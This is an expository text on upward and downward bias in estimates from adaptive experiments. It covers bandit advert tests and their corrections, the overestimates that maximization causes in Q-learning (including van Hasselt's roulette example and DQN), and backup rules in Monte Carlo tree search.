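Nie and colleagues' theorem applies when the advert is chosen in advance and the length of the test is fixed. Advertisers more often stop a test when the results look good and then report the winner's average. Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because these habits push the average up.

Stopping can have a large effect by itself. Suppose an advertiser shows one advert until somebody clicks on it. After N showings, the advert's average is 1/N, and the chance of needing exactly N showings is μ(1 − μ)^(N − 1). Adding up the possibilities gives an expected average of

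μ × log(1/μ)/(1 − μ)

For an advert with a true click rate of 5%, this comes to 15.8%. The average stops changing when good luck has pushed it highest, whereas in adaptive sampling it stops changing after bad luck.

Tests that compare two adverts have the same problem. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that alternates between two options and stops as soon as the first is convincingly ahead, or after 200 results. The first option's average was too high and the second's too low, so the test exaggerated the difference.

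Shin and colleagues find the direction of the bias when several of these effects are present by imagining that one of an advert's results is raised while every other possible result stays the same. They consider a number that equals 1 divided by the advert's final number of showings if the advertiser chooses it, and 0 otherwise. If raising a result can only increase this number, the chosen advert's average is too high or right in expectation. If raising a result can only decrease it, the average is too low or right in expectation.

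The lil' UCB algorithm reports a winner whose average is always biased upward, although its adaptive sampling, adaptive stopping and choice of a winner could seemingly bias the average in either direction. The algorithm stops when one option has more than a set multiple of all the other options' samples combined, and it reports that option. When the eventual winner gets luckier results, its rivals are sampled less, so it needs fewer samples to reach the multiple and the test ends sooner. In simulations, the bias was larger when the options were further apart, because the algorithm stopped after fewer samples.

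The three-showing example falls outside this rule, because a lucky click makes A more likely to win but also gets it another showing. Direct calculation shows that the higher average is expected to be 0.1875 too high. Even an advertiser who quotes the average of the advert with more showings can expect to report 0.625 when the true click rate is 0.5.

### Corrections and what they cost

Doctors run similar trials that assign more patients to the treatment that seems to be working. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of such designs in health research. Among the studies where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 calculated the chance of detecting a real effect, but only 8 of 35 measured the bias of the estimates, and 5 of 12 checked how often the confidence intervals contained the true value.

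Xu and colleagues recommend *held-out samples*. Whenever the algorithm picks an advert, the search engine shows it twice and records the two results in separate logs. The algorithm uses only one log to choose adverts, so the averages from the other log are unbiased. This is sample splitting carried out during the test, and it makes the learning stage take twice as long.

Even when the averages are unbiased, the winner still pays too much on average, because its price depends on the highest of its rivals' estimated scores, and picking the highest favours overestimates. An advertiser with a big lead can lower its price by bidding less than a click is worth. The algorithm then shows the rivals' adverts more often, so their estimates become less noisy and the highest of them falls. With only one rival, there is no highest score to pick, and this incentive almost disappears.

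*Inverse-probability weighting* uses all the data. It divides each result by the probability with which the algorithm picked that advert, and averages over all the rounds, counting zero for rounds that went to other adverts. A result that had a 10% chance of being collected counts ten times, which makes up for the nine times in ten that it would be missing. The estimate is unbiased, but it can be absurd. Suppose the third showing in the example goes to the leader with probability 90% and to the other advert with probability 10%. If A is behind but is shown anyway and gets a click, its estimate is (0 + 10)/2, a click rate of 500%.

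The method works only if every advert has some chance of being shown in every round. It therefore doesn't work with upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, which pick one advert with certainty.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) show in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* that weighting also makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. In their example, two equally good options split the first half of the sample evenly, and the leader then gets 90% of the second half. If an option falls behind, the second half adds nine times as much variance to its weighted estimate as it would if the option were leading (1/0.1 against 1/0.9). The estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one, even with a million observations.

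Hadad and colleagues fix this by giving each round a second weight. In the simplest version, this weight is proportional to the square root of the option's probability of being shown, so a result from an option with a 10% chance counts about 3.2 times instead of ten. Every round then contributes the same variance, however the test unfolds. When an option isn't shown in a round, they fill in its average so far, which reduces the variance further. A more elaborate version gives more weight to periods when the option was likely to be shown, and produces smaller errors and narrower intervals.

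In the simulations, three options shared 100,000 rounds under a form of Thompson sampling that kept each option's probability of being chosen above a slowly falling minimum. The intervals from the adaptive weights contained the true values roughly as often as they should, even when the worst option had only about 50 observations. Ordinary intervals around the plain averages missed the true values far too often when the options were equal or nearly so. When the options clearly differed, though, the plain average often had a smaller squared error than the adaptively weighted one.

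The adaptive weights bring back a small bias, which fades as data accumulate. They also require known probabilities that don't shrink too fast and a test length fixed in advance. An advertiser who uses a UCB rule or wants to stop at any moment can use *confidence sequences*, intervals that are valid at every point in the test, but these are usually wider.

Nie and colleagues proposed another correction, *conditional maximum likelihood*, which looks for the true values that make the results most likely, given the sequence of choices the algorithm made. They compared three corrections on short ε-greedy tests. The table shows each correction's average squared error as a percentage of the plain averages' error.

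| Test | Held-out samples | Inverse-probability weighting | Conditional maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options, 8 rounds | 123% | 295% | 76% |
| 2 options, 16 rounds | 123% | 244% | 52% |
| 5 options, 20 rounds | 123% | 399% | 94% |
| 5 options, 40 rounds | 135% | 290% | 62% |

Conditional maximum likelihood also removed more than 90% of the bias in these tests. But the analyst must know the algorithm exactly and add random noise to its choices during the test, so the method can't correct the bias in data that someone else has already collected.

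### Options that tie for best

Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, sort the remedies into three groups: reweighting, intervals that are always valid, and working out the unusual distribution that adaptive sampling produces. Several recent papers take the last approach or change the algorithm so that the distribution becomes normal again. One of these, *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025), reports interval widths and errors up to 50% smaller, with the biggest gains for quantities the experiment was not designed to measure.

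The most difficult case is a tie for best. Han (2026) proved in *Thompson sampling* that the number of times an option is shown becomes predictable as the test runs if the option is inferior or is the only best one. If several options tie for best, their shares stay random however long the test runs. One test may show A most of the time and another may show B, and the averages of the tied options then don't follow a normal distribution. Their distribution depends only on how many options are tied, so an analyst who knows that number can simulate the distribution and build valid intervals.

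In *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, Yan and Zhong (2026) change the algorithm instead. They either make its random draws more variable or add a bonus to each average, as UCB rules do. With either change, tied options end up with equal shares of the showings, and ordinary confidence intervals become valid in long tests. Both changes also show inferior options more often, by a factor that must grow with the length of the test but can grow as slowly as the designer likes.

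Under UCB rules the shares of tied options also settle, but the bias fades very slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated how slowly. Divide an option's error by its standard error. If m options tie for best after T rounds of UCB1, and σ is the standard deviation of a single result, this ratio averages about

−(1 − 1/m) × σ/√(2 log T)

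With three tied options, 1,000 rounds and σ = 0.99, the expected shortfall is 0.18. A one-sided test for whether an option falls short of a stated value, with a nominal error rate of 5%, then gives a false alarm 6.8% of the time, and still 6.6% with 10,000 rounds. A two-sided test needs no correction, because the extra false alarms on one side are nearly offset by fewer on the other. For a one-sided test, the analyst can add the expected shortfall back, but must know σ and how many options are tied.

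A single best option has almost no bias, because it gets nearly all the showings whatever its early results. An inferior option's bias is small compared with its standard error, because it has few showings. But that bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T, where T is the number of rounds, so after a million rounds it is still half what it was after a thousand. This may be why the revenue loss that Xu and colleagues found was so persistent, since the engine sets its price from an inferior advert's click rate.

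A designer can reduce the bias by using a larger bonus, which makes the algorithm explore more. Wang and colleagues show that doubling the bonus halves the standardized bias of every option except the best one, if there is a single best. Doubling the bonus also quadruples the regret, because the algorithm shows inferior adverts about four times as often.

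## Teaching a program to play roulette with Q-learning

When a program plays a board game or plans a robot's route, each choice also determines what it faces next, so the value of a choice depends on the choices that follow. This isn't true of adverts, where showing one today doesn't change which are available tomorrow. Q-learning, a standard method for problems where choices affect later ones, takes the highest of several noisy estimates each time it updates an estimate.

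Researchers call the program's current situation its *state* and its available choices *actions*. Each action earns a reward, which may be zero or negative, and leads to a new state. A *discount* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. An action's true value is the average discounted total that the program would collect if it took that action and then made the best choice at every later step.

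Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The program stores an estimate for every action in every state. After taking an action, it receives a reward, sees the new state, and calculates a target:

target = reward + discount × (highest estimate in the new state)

It then moves the old estimate part of the way toward the target:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (target − old estimate)

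Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, and the new state has two actions with estimates of 5 and 6. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 4 to 4.24.

The 6 in this calculation is the higher of two noisy figures, so it is probably too high. The program carries part of the excess into the new estimate, which may later be the highest one when the program updates an earlier state. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) identifies this as the optimizer's curse and describes the result as a feedback loop.

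### 170 bets and the option to leave

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt applied Q-learning to roulette. On each turn, the player either makes one of 170 possible $1 bets, such as on a single number or a color, or leaves the table, which earns $0. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After each spin, the player has the same choices again. The best plan is to leave at once, so being at the table is worth $0 and a typical bet is worth −$0.053.

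The program used a discount factor of 0.95 and started with every estimate at $0. In each trial, it updated its estimate for each of the 171 actions once. The learning rate in trial t was 1/t. After 100,000 trials, its estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. A player would have to win about $1.13 per spin forever for a bet to be worth that much.

Most of the excess arises in the earliest trials. A winning bet on a single number earns $35, and with so many bets on the table, at least one is likely to pay well right away. In the next trial, the target for every bet includes 95% of that win, because every bet leads back to the same table. The final estimates lie within 4 cents of one another because they all include the same inflated figure.

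The excess then fades very slowly. If every bet's estimate is too high by B, the next target is too high by 0.95B, so an update with a learning rate of 1/t removes only 0.05B/t. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.05), and halving it takes about a million (2^20) times as many trials. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier bound on how much data Q-learning needs, and that bound contains the same factor of 2^20 for this learning rate and discount.

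Van Hasselt also tried a learning rate of 1/t^0.8, which gives recent results more weight. Old errors fade faster, but each estimate averages over fewer results and is noisier. After 100,000 trials, the program's estimates of the bets' values were still between $9.58 and $9.64.

### The overestimate in one update

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz had calculated the size of the effect much earlier, in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They assumed that the new state has n actions with the same true value, and that each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e.

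The oil companies' estimates of a tract had errors of the same shape, so the highest of the n errors again averages e(n − 1)/(n + 1). The target multiplies the highest estimate by the discount, and the reward adds no bias, so

overestimate in one update = discount × e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With ten actions, the highest error averages 0.82e. If one action is better than the rest by more than 2e, it always has the highest estimate, so there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its maximum in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and smaller in games, where a position usually has few good moves.

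### How the overestimate accumulates

Suppose every state has 10 equally good actions, e is 1, the discount is 0.99, and the estimates have fresh errors in every state. If the estimates in the new state are already too high by B on average, the highest of them is too high by B + 9/11. The updated estimate is then too high by 0.99 × (B + 9/11). The bias stops growing when this equals B, which gives

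B = 0.99 × (9/11)/(1 − 0.99) = 81

The program values every action as if each future step paid an extra 0.81. The bias builds up along a chain of updates because each state takes its target from the next one. If the last state has no bias, the bias is 0.81 after one update, 7.7 after 10, 51 after 100 and 80 after 500. The same errors produce a bias of 7.4 at a discount of 0.9 and 817 at 0.999.

An experiment in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) supports the calculation. With random noise added to the next state's estimates in every target, Q-learning's estimates settled above the true values. Q-learning still learned faster than a method that averages the estimates for the next actions instead of taking the highest.

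81 is a worst case because the calculation assumes that all actions are equally good in every state. In practice, the bias disappears wherever one action is clearly best. The calculation also assumes that the chain of updates never ends, though many tasks stop after a few dozen steps, and that the errors stay equally large however long the program learns.

The bias can be smaller or larger when errors are not independent. Errors that the actions share reduce it, as they do for projects. In simulations by Waltz and Okhrin, the highest estimate was more biased when successive measurements of the same option were correlated, because each new measurement then adds less information. Both kinds of correlation are common in reinforcement learning.

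Errors with other distributions can produce a larger bias than uniform errors, but if no error is larger than 1, the bias can't exceed 99. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that when the actions in a state are equally good, and their n errors add up to zero and have an average square of C, the highest error is at least √(C/(n − 1)). Uniform errors between −1 and 1 have an average square of 1/3, so the minimum for 10 actions is 0.19 per update, which accumulates to 19 at a discount of 0.99.

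The bias accumulates less if the program uses real rewards for longer, as Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993. In the example, adding up the rewards of 10 actual steps before consulting an estimate reduces the bias from 81 to 7.7, because the program takes a maximum only once every 10 steps and discounts it more heavily. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) derives a similar reduction for the accumulation of estimation errors in general, by a factor of up to h for h steps. But if the 10 recorded actions weren't the best ones, the target will be too low. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that this second error grows with the number of steps and does not average out.

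### Noisy rewards and fitted functions

In roulette, the errors come from random rewards, and more data reduces them. *ADDQ* (2025) considers a simple problem with k equally good actions and normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. After n rounds, the overestimate is at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, so quadrupling the rounds halves this lower bound. If the program stores its estimates in a table, keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace, the estimates converge to the true values.

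The bias still makes learning slower. Li and colleagues proved that in the hardest problems, the amount of data Q-learning needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − discount). When each state has only one action, so there is no maximum to take, it grows with the third power. At a discount of 0.99, the extra power is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate upper bounds for overestimates and underestimates, and the bound for overestimates can shrink more slowly. Lee notes that actual overestimates need not last longer, because these are only upper bounds.

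A table is impractical when there are too many states, as with the possible screens of a video game. Programs instead fit a function, usually a neural network, that estimates values for states they have never seen. The fitted function makes errors even when rewards are not random. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this with ten actions that had the same true value in every state. They fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at some of the states, using a different selection of states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the known points exactly but had larger errors between them, and the overestimate grew.

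More training may not remove such errors. Thrun and Schwartz pointed out that a function of fixed size often keeps some error however much data it is trained on, so assuming that errors never shrink is more realistic for a neural network than for a table.

### When the bias changes the choice

If every estimate were too high by the same amount, even by 81, the order of the actions would stay the same and the program would choose as well as before. In roulette the bias is uneven, because leaving the table always pays exactly $0 and ends the game, so there are no later winnings to overestimate. The estimates for the bets rise above $0 while the estimate for leaving stays at $0, so a player who followed them would keep betting and lose money.

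The bias can also be uneven when every update adds the same excess, because some states are further from the end of the chain than others. Thrun and Schwartz considered a task with a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal. An action's true value is lower the more steps remain, so higher values indicate that the goal is closer. The table shows the effect of overestimation with five actions and e = 0.1, if the overestimate is as large as possible at every step.

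| Steps left after this one | True value, discount 0.9 | Estimate, discount 0.9 | True value, discount 0.95 | Estimate, discount 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 1.17 |

At a discount of 0.9, the estimates are too high but in the right order. At 0.95, they rise with distance from the goal, so the program would move away from it. The order reverses when the discount is greater than 1/(1 + c), where c is the average of the highest error. Here c is 0.067, so the limit is about 0.94.

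Thrun and Schwartz also calculated how small the errors must be if only the first step of a route has an overestimate. Even then, learning a 60-step route with five actions requires errors smaller than 0.0094, under 1% of the reward. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and it never learned to do so at a discount of 0.98 or above. With one type of fitted function, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

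Van Hasselt and colleagues tested for the effect in the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that plays Atari video games by estimating the values of actions from the screen. It overestimated them in all 49 games. It still played Pong optimally, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores fell as its estimates began to climb. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to pick the next action and another to value it, though, as with sample splitting, the result can be too low. Adapting this idea to DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%.

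Overestimation can occasionally help. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) built a game with two starting actions. One ends the game with a reward of 0, and the other leads to a state with eight actions. Each of the eight gives a random reward within 1 of the same average. After one try of each, the highest reward is expected to be 0.78 above that average, so the state looks attractive whether or not it is. When the average was −0.1, Q-learning was slow to learn to avoid the state, and double Q-learning learned fastest. When the average was 0.1, Q-learning learned fastest, and double Q-learning undervalued the state and settled on the wrong choice.

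In the second case, overestimation has the same effect as the bonus in an upper confidence bound rule. But that bonus shrinks with repeated tries, while in roulette the estimates were still more than $20 too high after 100,000 tries of each bet.

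## Backing up values in game-tree search

Q-learning builds up its values over many games. A program can also work out a value by searching ahead from the current position before each move. This search needs a *backup*, a rule that turns the values of later positions into a value for an earlier one. One such rule takes the highest estimate, which introduces maximization bias into every position the rule values.

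Chess programs traditionally looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula and assumed that each side would pick its best move. This failed in Go because nobody could write a good enough formula. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) describes a program that needs no such formula. It plays many games to the end with more or less random moves and uses the results to decide which lines to examine more closely.

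Each simulated game in *Monte Carlo tree search* has four steps. In selection, the program starts from the current position and follows moves it has already stored, favouring those that have done well. In expansion, it stores a new position at the end of that path. In simulation, it finishes the game with quick, random moves. In backup, it uses the result to update the value of every stored position along the path.

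In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* introduced the best-known version, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees). UCT treats each position as a separate bandit problem and chooses moves with a rule like UCB1, the bonus rule from the advert tests. A position's value is the average result of all the simulations that passed through it.

### Average or maximum at one position

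Suppose a player has two possible moves, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 40%. The position is worth 0.6, because a good player will choose the better move. A search program has simulated the better move 80 times and the other 20 times. The expected average of all 100 results is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, which is too low because a fifth of the simulations went to the worse move. If the program instead uses the higher of the two moves' averages, the expected estimate is about 0.603, which is only slightly too high because the worse move seldom has the higher average.

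If both moves win half the time, the position is worth 0.5. Averaging all the results errs when the moves differ in strength, but here it gives the right value on average. Taking the higher of the two moves' averages overestimates the value by about 0.05 on average, because the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.125 and the program always picks the luckier move.

These figures apply when the number of tries for each move is fixed in advance. In a real search, the program uses the results so far to choose which move to try next, so each move's own average tends to be slightly too low, as with the adverts.

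More simulations reduce the error in both the maximum and the overall average. The maximum improves because each move's average becomes more precise, but the overall average improves only if the program tries the worse move a smaller share of the time. With win rates of 0.6 and 0.4, UCB1 would try the worse move roughly 30 times in the first 100 simulations but only about 310 times in the first 10,000. The overall average's shortfall from 0.6 would drop from about 0.06 to 0.006.

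Kocsis and Szepesvári tested the alternatives on random game trees. A program that spread its tries evenly and averaged the results kept picking wrong moves however long it ran. Using maxima instead of averages (and minima for the opponent) made it fail even more often, although it would eventually have found the right move. UCT found the right move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta, the standard method in chess.

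### Coulom's measurements in Go

Coulom compared backups in Crazy Stone, his program for the 9 × 9 board. He took 1,500 positions from games the program had played against itself and ran 524,288 simulations on each. At each doubling of the number of simulations, he compared every backup's value with the program's own value after twice as many simulations. The table gives the average error in points of the final score, with the typical (root-mean-square) error in brackets.

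| Simulations | Average of all results | Highest move value | Mixed backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 (6.44) | +37.00 (41.70) | −1.43 (5.29) |
| 1,024 | −4.86 (6.26) | +7.91 (9.48) | +0.13 (3.06) |
| 4,096 | −1.55 (2.84) | +3.33 (4.48) | +0.69 (2.05) |
| 16,384 | −0.57 (2.34) | +0.01 (2.45) | −0.19 (2.10) |
| 65,536 | −0.50 (2.03) | +0.23 (1.83) | +0.01 (1.70) |
| 262,144 | −0.58 (1.85) | +0.25 (1.49) | −0.02 (1.39) |

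The board has 81 points, so after 128 simulations the program has tried most first moves only once or twice, and the highest value is little more than the score of its luckiest random game. Backing up the average was more accurate than backing up the maximum up to 32,768 simulations, and less accurate from 65,536 on. Coulom also tried backing up the value of the most-tried move instead of the highest value. This helped little at first, and the average error after 128 simulations was +35.3 points. After 262,144 simulations, it cut the error from +0.25 to +0.07.

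The mixed backup combines the best move's value with the average of all results. The best move's value gets a weight of n/(n + 162), where n is the number of simulations that tried that move, and the average gets the rest. Once a position has had more than 1,296 simulations, the formula uses an eighth of that position's simulation count instead of 162. If 20 of 100 simulations tried the best move, its value has a weight of 11%, and if 900 of 1,000 did, it has a weight of 85%.

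This is a form of shrinkage. If the executive's estimate is an average of n results, its weight has the same form, except that 162 is replaced by the error variance of a single result divided by the variance of the true values. Coulom found 162 by trial, and using it amounts to assuming that the standard deviation of one random game's result is about 13 times that of the moves' true values.

The comparison favours the mixed backup, because Coulom tuned it to match its own value after twice as many simulations and then treated that value as the true one. The errors of the other two backups still have the signs that theory predicts. Crazy Stone won 61% of 100 games against Indigo, another Monte Carlo program, but the two differed in several other ways, so the match doesn't show how much the backup contributed.

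### Planning problems with few good routes

Researchers use the same search for planning problems in which chance takes the place of an opponent. The value of an action is then an average over its possible outcomes, and the value of a situation is the value of its best action.

In *Trial-Based Heuristic Tree Search for Finite Horizon MDPs*, Keller and Helmert (2013) changed only how UCT values a situation. Their MaxUCT still averages over the outcomes of each action, but it gives a situation the value of its best action instead of the average over all actions tried. They wanted to prevent one disastrous try of a bad action from distorting the average for a long time. For example, if 10 of 100 tries go to an action worth 0 and the rest go to the best action, worth 90, the average is 81, and raising it to 89 takes 800 more tries of the best action.

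On 80 problems from a 2011 planning competition, both methods scored 0.86 out of 1 overall. MaxUCT did better where a plan needed a long chain of correct steps, such as crossing a road through traffic (0.96 against 0.85). It did worse on a navigation task (0.66 against 0.81) and a reconnaissance task (0.88 against 0.99). Keller and Helmert blame these losses on poor starting estimates. MaxUCT passes these estimates up the tree, and taking the maximum favors the ones that are too high.

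Weighting outcomes by their known probabilities, instead of by how often they came up in the simulations, raised the score further, to 0.90. Ending each simulation as soon as it reached a new situation, which concentrates the search near the start, raised it to 0.97.

Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016), in *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built a family of backups that range from ordinary averaging to taking the maximum. At each step back up the path, the program passes on a blend of the highest estimate in that situation, with weight 1 − λ, and the result from below in the current simulation, with weight λ. A λ of 1 gives ordinary averaging and a λ of 0 gives the maximum.

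Khandelwal and colleagues tested 12 planning problems and found that the best λ ranged from 0 to 1. In four of the problems, some λ below 1 was significantly better than averaging. In a problem about scheduling lifts, backing up the maximum scored −84 and averaging scored −110. The program tried all actions equally often, to isolate the effect of the backup. This puts averaging at a disadvantage, because it relies on the program moving its tries toward the better actions. But in the lift problem, averaging did no better when the program chose its tries by UCT's rule.

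They also tested when each backup works best. An agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal worth 100 points, losing 1 point per step, and each move goes astray 7.5% of the time. Some squares are traps that end the trip with no reward. The table shows the average total reward.

| λ | No traps | 3 traps | 9 traps | 18 traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 90.4 | 11.3 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| 0.4 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 62.2 | 10.1 |
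| 0.2 | 87.7 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 13.2 |
| 0 (maximum) | 84.5 | 79.8 | 67.0 | 15.8 |

Averaging works better when there are no traps, since many routes are then about equally good. With traps, a square may have one safe move worth 90 and three moves worth 0. If the agent tries each move equally often, averaging gives the square a value of 22.5, so the agent avoids the only way through. The same two cases arose in the single position with two moves, but here they repeat along a whole route.

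### The power mean

Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proposed a backup with one adjustable number, p. If the program has tried move i in a share w(i) of the simulations and its average result is X(i), the position's value is

(Σ w(i) × X(i)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p grows, the largest X(i) dominates the sum and the value approaches the maximum. The table uses p = 10 for the position with two moves, again with 80 and 20 tries.

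| Backup | Moves worth 0.6 and 0.4 | Both worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Average (p = 1) | 0.560 | 0.500 |
| Power mean (p = 10) | 0.589 | 0.519 |
| Maximum | 0.603 | 0.550 |

The power mean is wrong in both cases, but each time it is closer than the worse of the other two. The right p also depends on the scale of the scores. If every result were 10 points higher, p = 10 would give 10.563 in the first case, hardly more than the average of 10.56. The formula also needs positive numbers, so Dam and colleagues rescaled all rewards to between 0 and 1 for some of their tests.

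In a version of Pac-Man where the player sees only nearby squares, the power mean with p = 10 scored 53.3 after 65,536 simulations per move, compared with 32.4 for averaging and 15.0 for the maximum. The maximum did no better with 65,536 simulations than with 1,024. In a task about crossing slippery ice, the power mean with p = 2.2 succeeded 81% of the time with the largest number of simulations, compared with 69% for both averaging and the maximum.

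On the ice task, Dam and colleagues raised p until the results got worse and reported the best result, so the power mean benefits from some selection. The 21-point gap in the Pac-Man game is too large for selection to explain, since each score has a standard error of about 1.5. The best p was 2.2, 3 and 10 in three different tasks, so users have to tune it for each problem.

Li and Lim (2020), in *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search*, point out that averaging is slow to reach the true value when two players take turns. They used an automatic search to find the best backup rule within two flexible families.

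### Errors that pass through several levels

These errors combine when choice and chance alternate, as in *sparse sampling*, a method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng. As Kocsis and Szepesvári describe it, the planner uses a simulator to try every action in the current state a fixed number of times, then does the same in each state it reaches, down to a fixed depth. It then works back from the end, averaging over the outcomes of each action and taking the maximum over actions.

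Suppose a planner has two actions in every state and tries each 10 times. It wins half the time whatever it does, so all true values are 0.5. At the last choice, it estimates each action's value by averaging 10 wins and losses, and the higher of the two estimates is 0.59 on average. One step earlier, it averages 10 of these higher estimates for each action. This cuts their scatter by a factor of about three but leaves the excess of 0.09, because each of the 10 is too high by that much on average. Taking the higher of the two new averages adds a further 0.02. After three or more steps, the estimate settles at about 0.62.

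The overestimate stops growing here because the estimates near the start are based on so many simulated endings that they have little noise. In the earlier Q-learning calculation, the errors were equally large in every state, so the bias could grow to 81.

With an opponent, every second choice is a minimum, which errs low instead of high. In this example the errors only partly cancel, because the choice nearest the end has the noisiest estimates. The estimate is about 0.57 if the planner has the last choice and 0.43 if the opponent does. When a lone planner averages over actions instead of taking the maximum, the shortfalls add up. If the average is 0.04 too low at every choice, as with the moves worth 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.20 too low after five choices.

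Sparse sampling can always get close to the best action, however many states there are, but it requires an enormous amount of computation. The depth needed grows in proportion to log(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount and ε is the tolerated error. The number of branches grows in proportion to K/(ε(1 − γ)), where K is the number of actions. With two actions, a discount of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the depth is about 46 and there are some 200 branches, ignoring constants. Even five steps of the small example take 3.2 million simulated endings.

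In *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007) studied the same alternation with real data in mind. In their example, one of two methods of teaching mathematics works better in some school districts and the other works better in the rest. A planner wants to know what the national average score would be if every district used its better method. The obvious way to estimate this is to take the higher sample average in each district and then average over districts.

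Suppose the two methods are equally good everywhere and each sample average has a standard error of 1 point. In every district, the higher of the two averages is then 0.56 points too high on average. The standard error of the national figure falls from 0.18 points with 20 districts to 0.02 with 2,000, but the excess stays at 0.56. Adding students in each district reduces the excess, while adding districts only makes the planner more confident in a wrong figure.

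Rogard and colleagues tried two remedies. One, the parametric bootstrap, calculates how large the excess would be if the observed difference between the methods were the true one, and subtracts that amount. When the methods are alike, the observed difference is usually larger than the true one, so the correction is too small. In the example it would remove about 0.23 of the 0.56 points.

The other remedy, hierarchical Bayes, shrinks each method's average in a district toward that method's national average, much as empirical Bayes does. It then averages the higher of the two true scores over the posterior distribution. That figure suits a planner who will learn which method is better before choosing, but a planner who must choose now should use the higher of the two posterior means.

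The simulation covered 20 districts with 3 students per method in each. The bootstrap and hierarchical Bayes cut the bias by similar amounts, but the bootstrap made the estimates more variable, so its typical error was larger than with no correction. Hierarchical Bayes reduced both bias and variance. Shrinkage usually reduces variance but adds some bias, but here the bias came from noise, which shrinkage removes. Hierarchical Bayes did not always pick the better method for a district more often than the raw averages did.

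### Search with neural networks and a gap in the proofs

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi in 2017 by playing against itself, backs up averages. It scores each new position with a neural network instead of playing random games from it, and the value of a move is the average of all the scores the search has found beyond it. In match play, the program makes the move it has tried most often.

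A network always gives the same position the same score, so repeated visits don't reduce its error there. The program's developers argued that averaging over many different positions lets such errors cancel, while a strict maximum passes the largest ones up to the current position. Fitted functions in Q-learning raise the same concern.

AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves also turned out to be closer than UCT's to what the theory requires. Kocsis and Szepesvári had argued that UCT's average approaches the true value at a rate of log(n)/n for n simulations. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the proof incomplete. UCT's bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of simulations, which is enough if large errors in a move's average become exponentially rare. But a move's results come from another bandit further down the tree, whose own choices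 are still changing, so large errors become rare more slowly.

Shah and colleagues fixed the argument by using a bonus that grows as a power of the number of simulations. For a position with 10,000 simulations and a move with 100 of them, UCB1's bonus is 0.43, while a power rule such as 10,000^(1/4)/√100 gives 1. They note that programs like AlphaZero already used a similar bonus. The larger bonus sends more simulations to inferior moves, so an average takes longer to recover from those moves' results.

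The proof for the power mean had the same flaw. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, replaced it with one that uses a power bonus and allows for random outcomes. They prove that the error in the value of the current state shrinks as 1/√n after n simulations, the same rate as for averaging. Ignoring constants, this is about ten times as large at 10,000 simulations as the log(n)/n originally claimed. The proof assumes one clearly best action in each state, so it does not cover ties, where a high power overestimates most.

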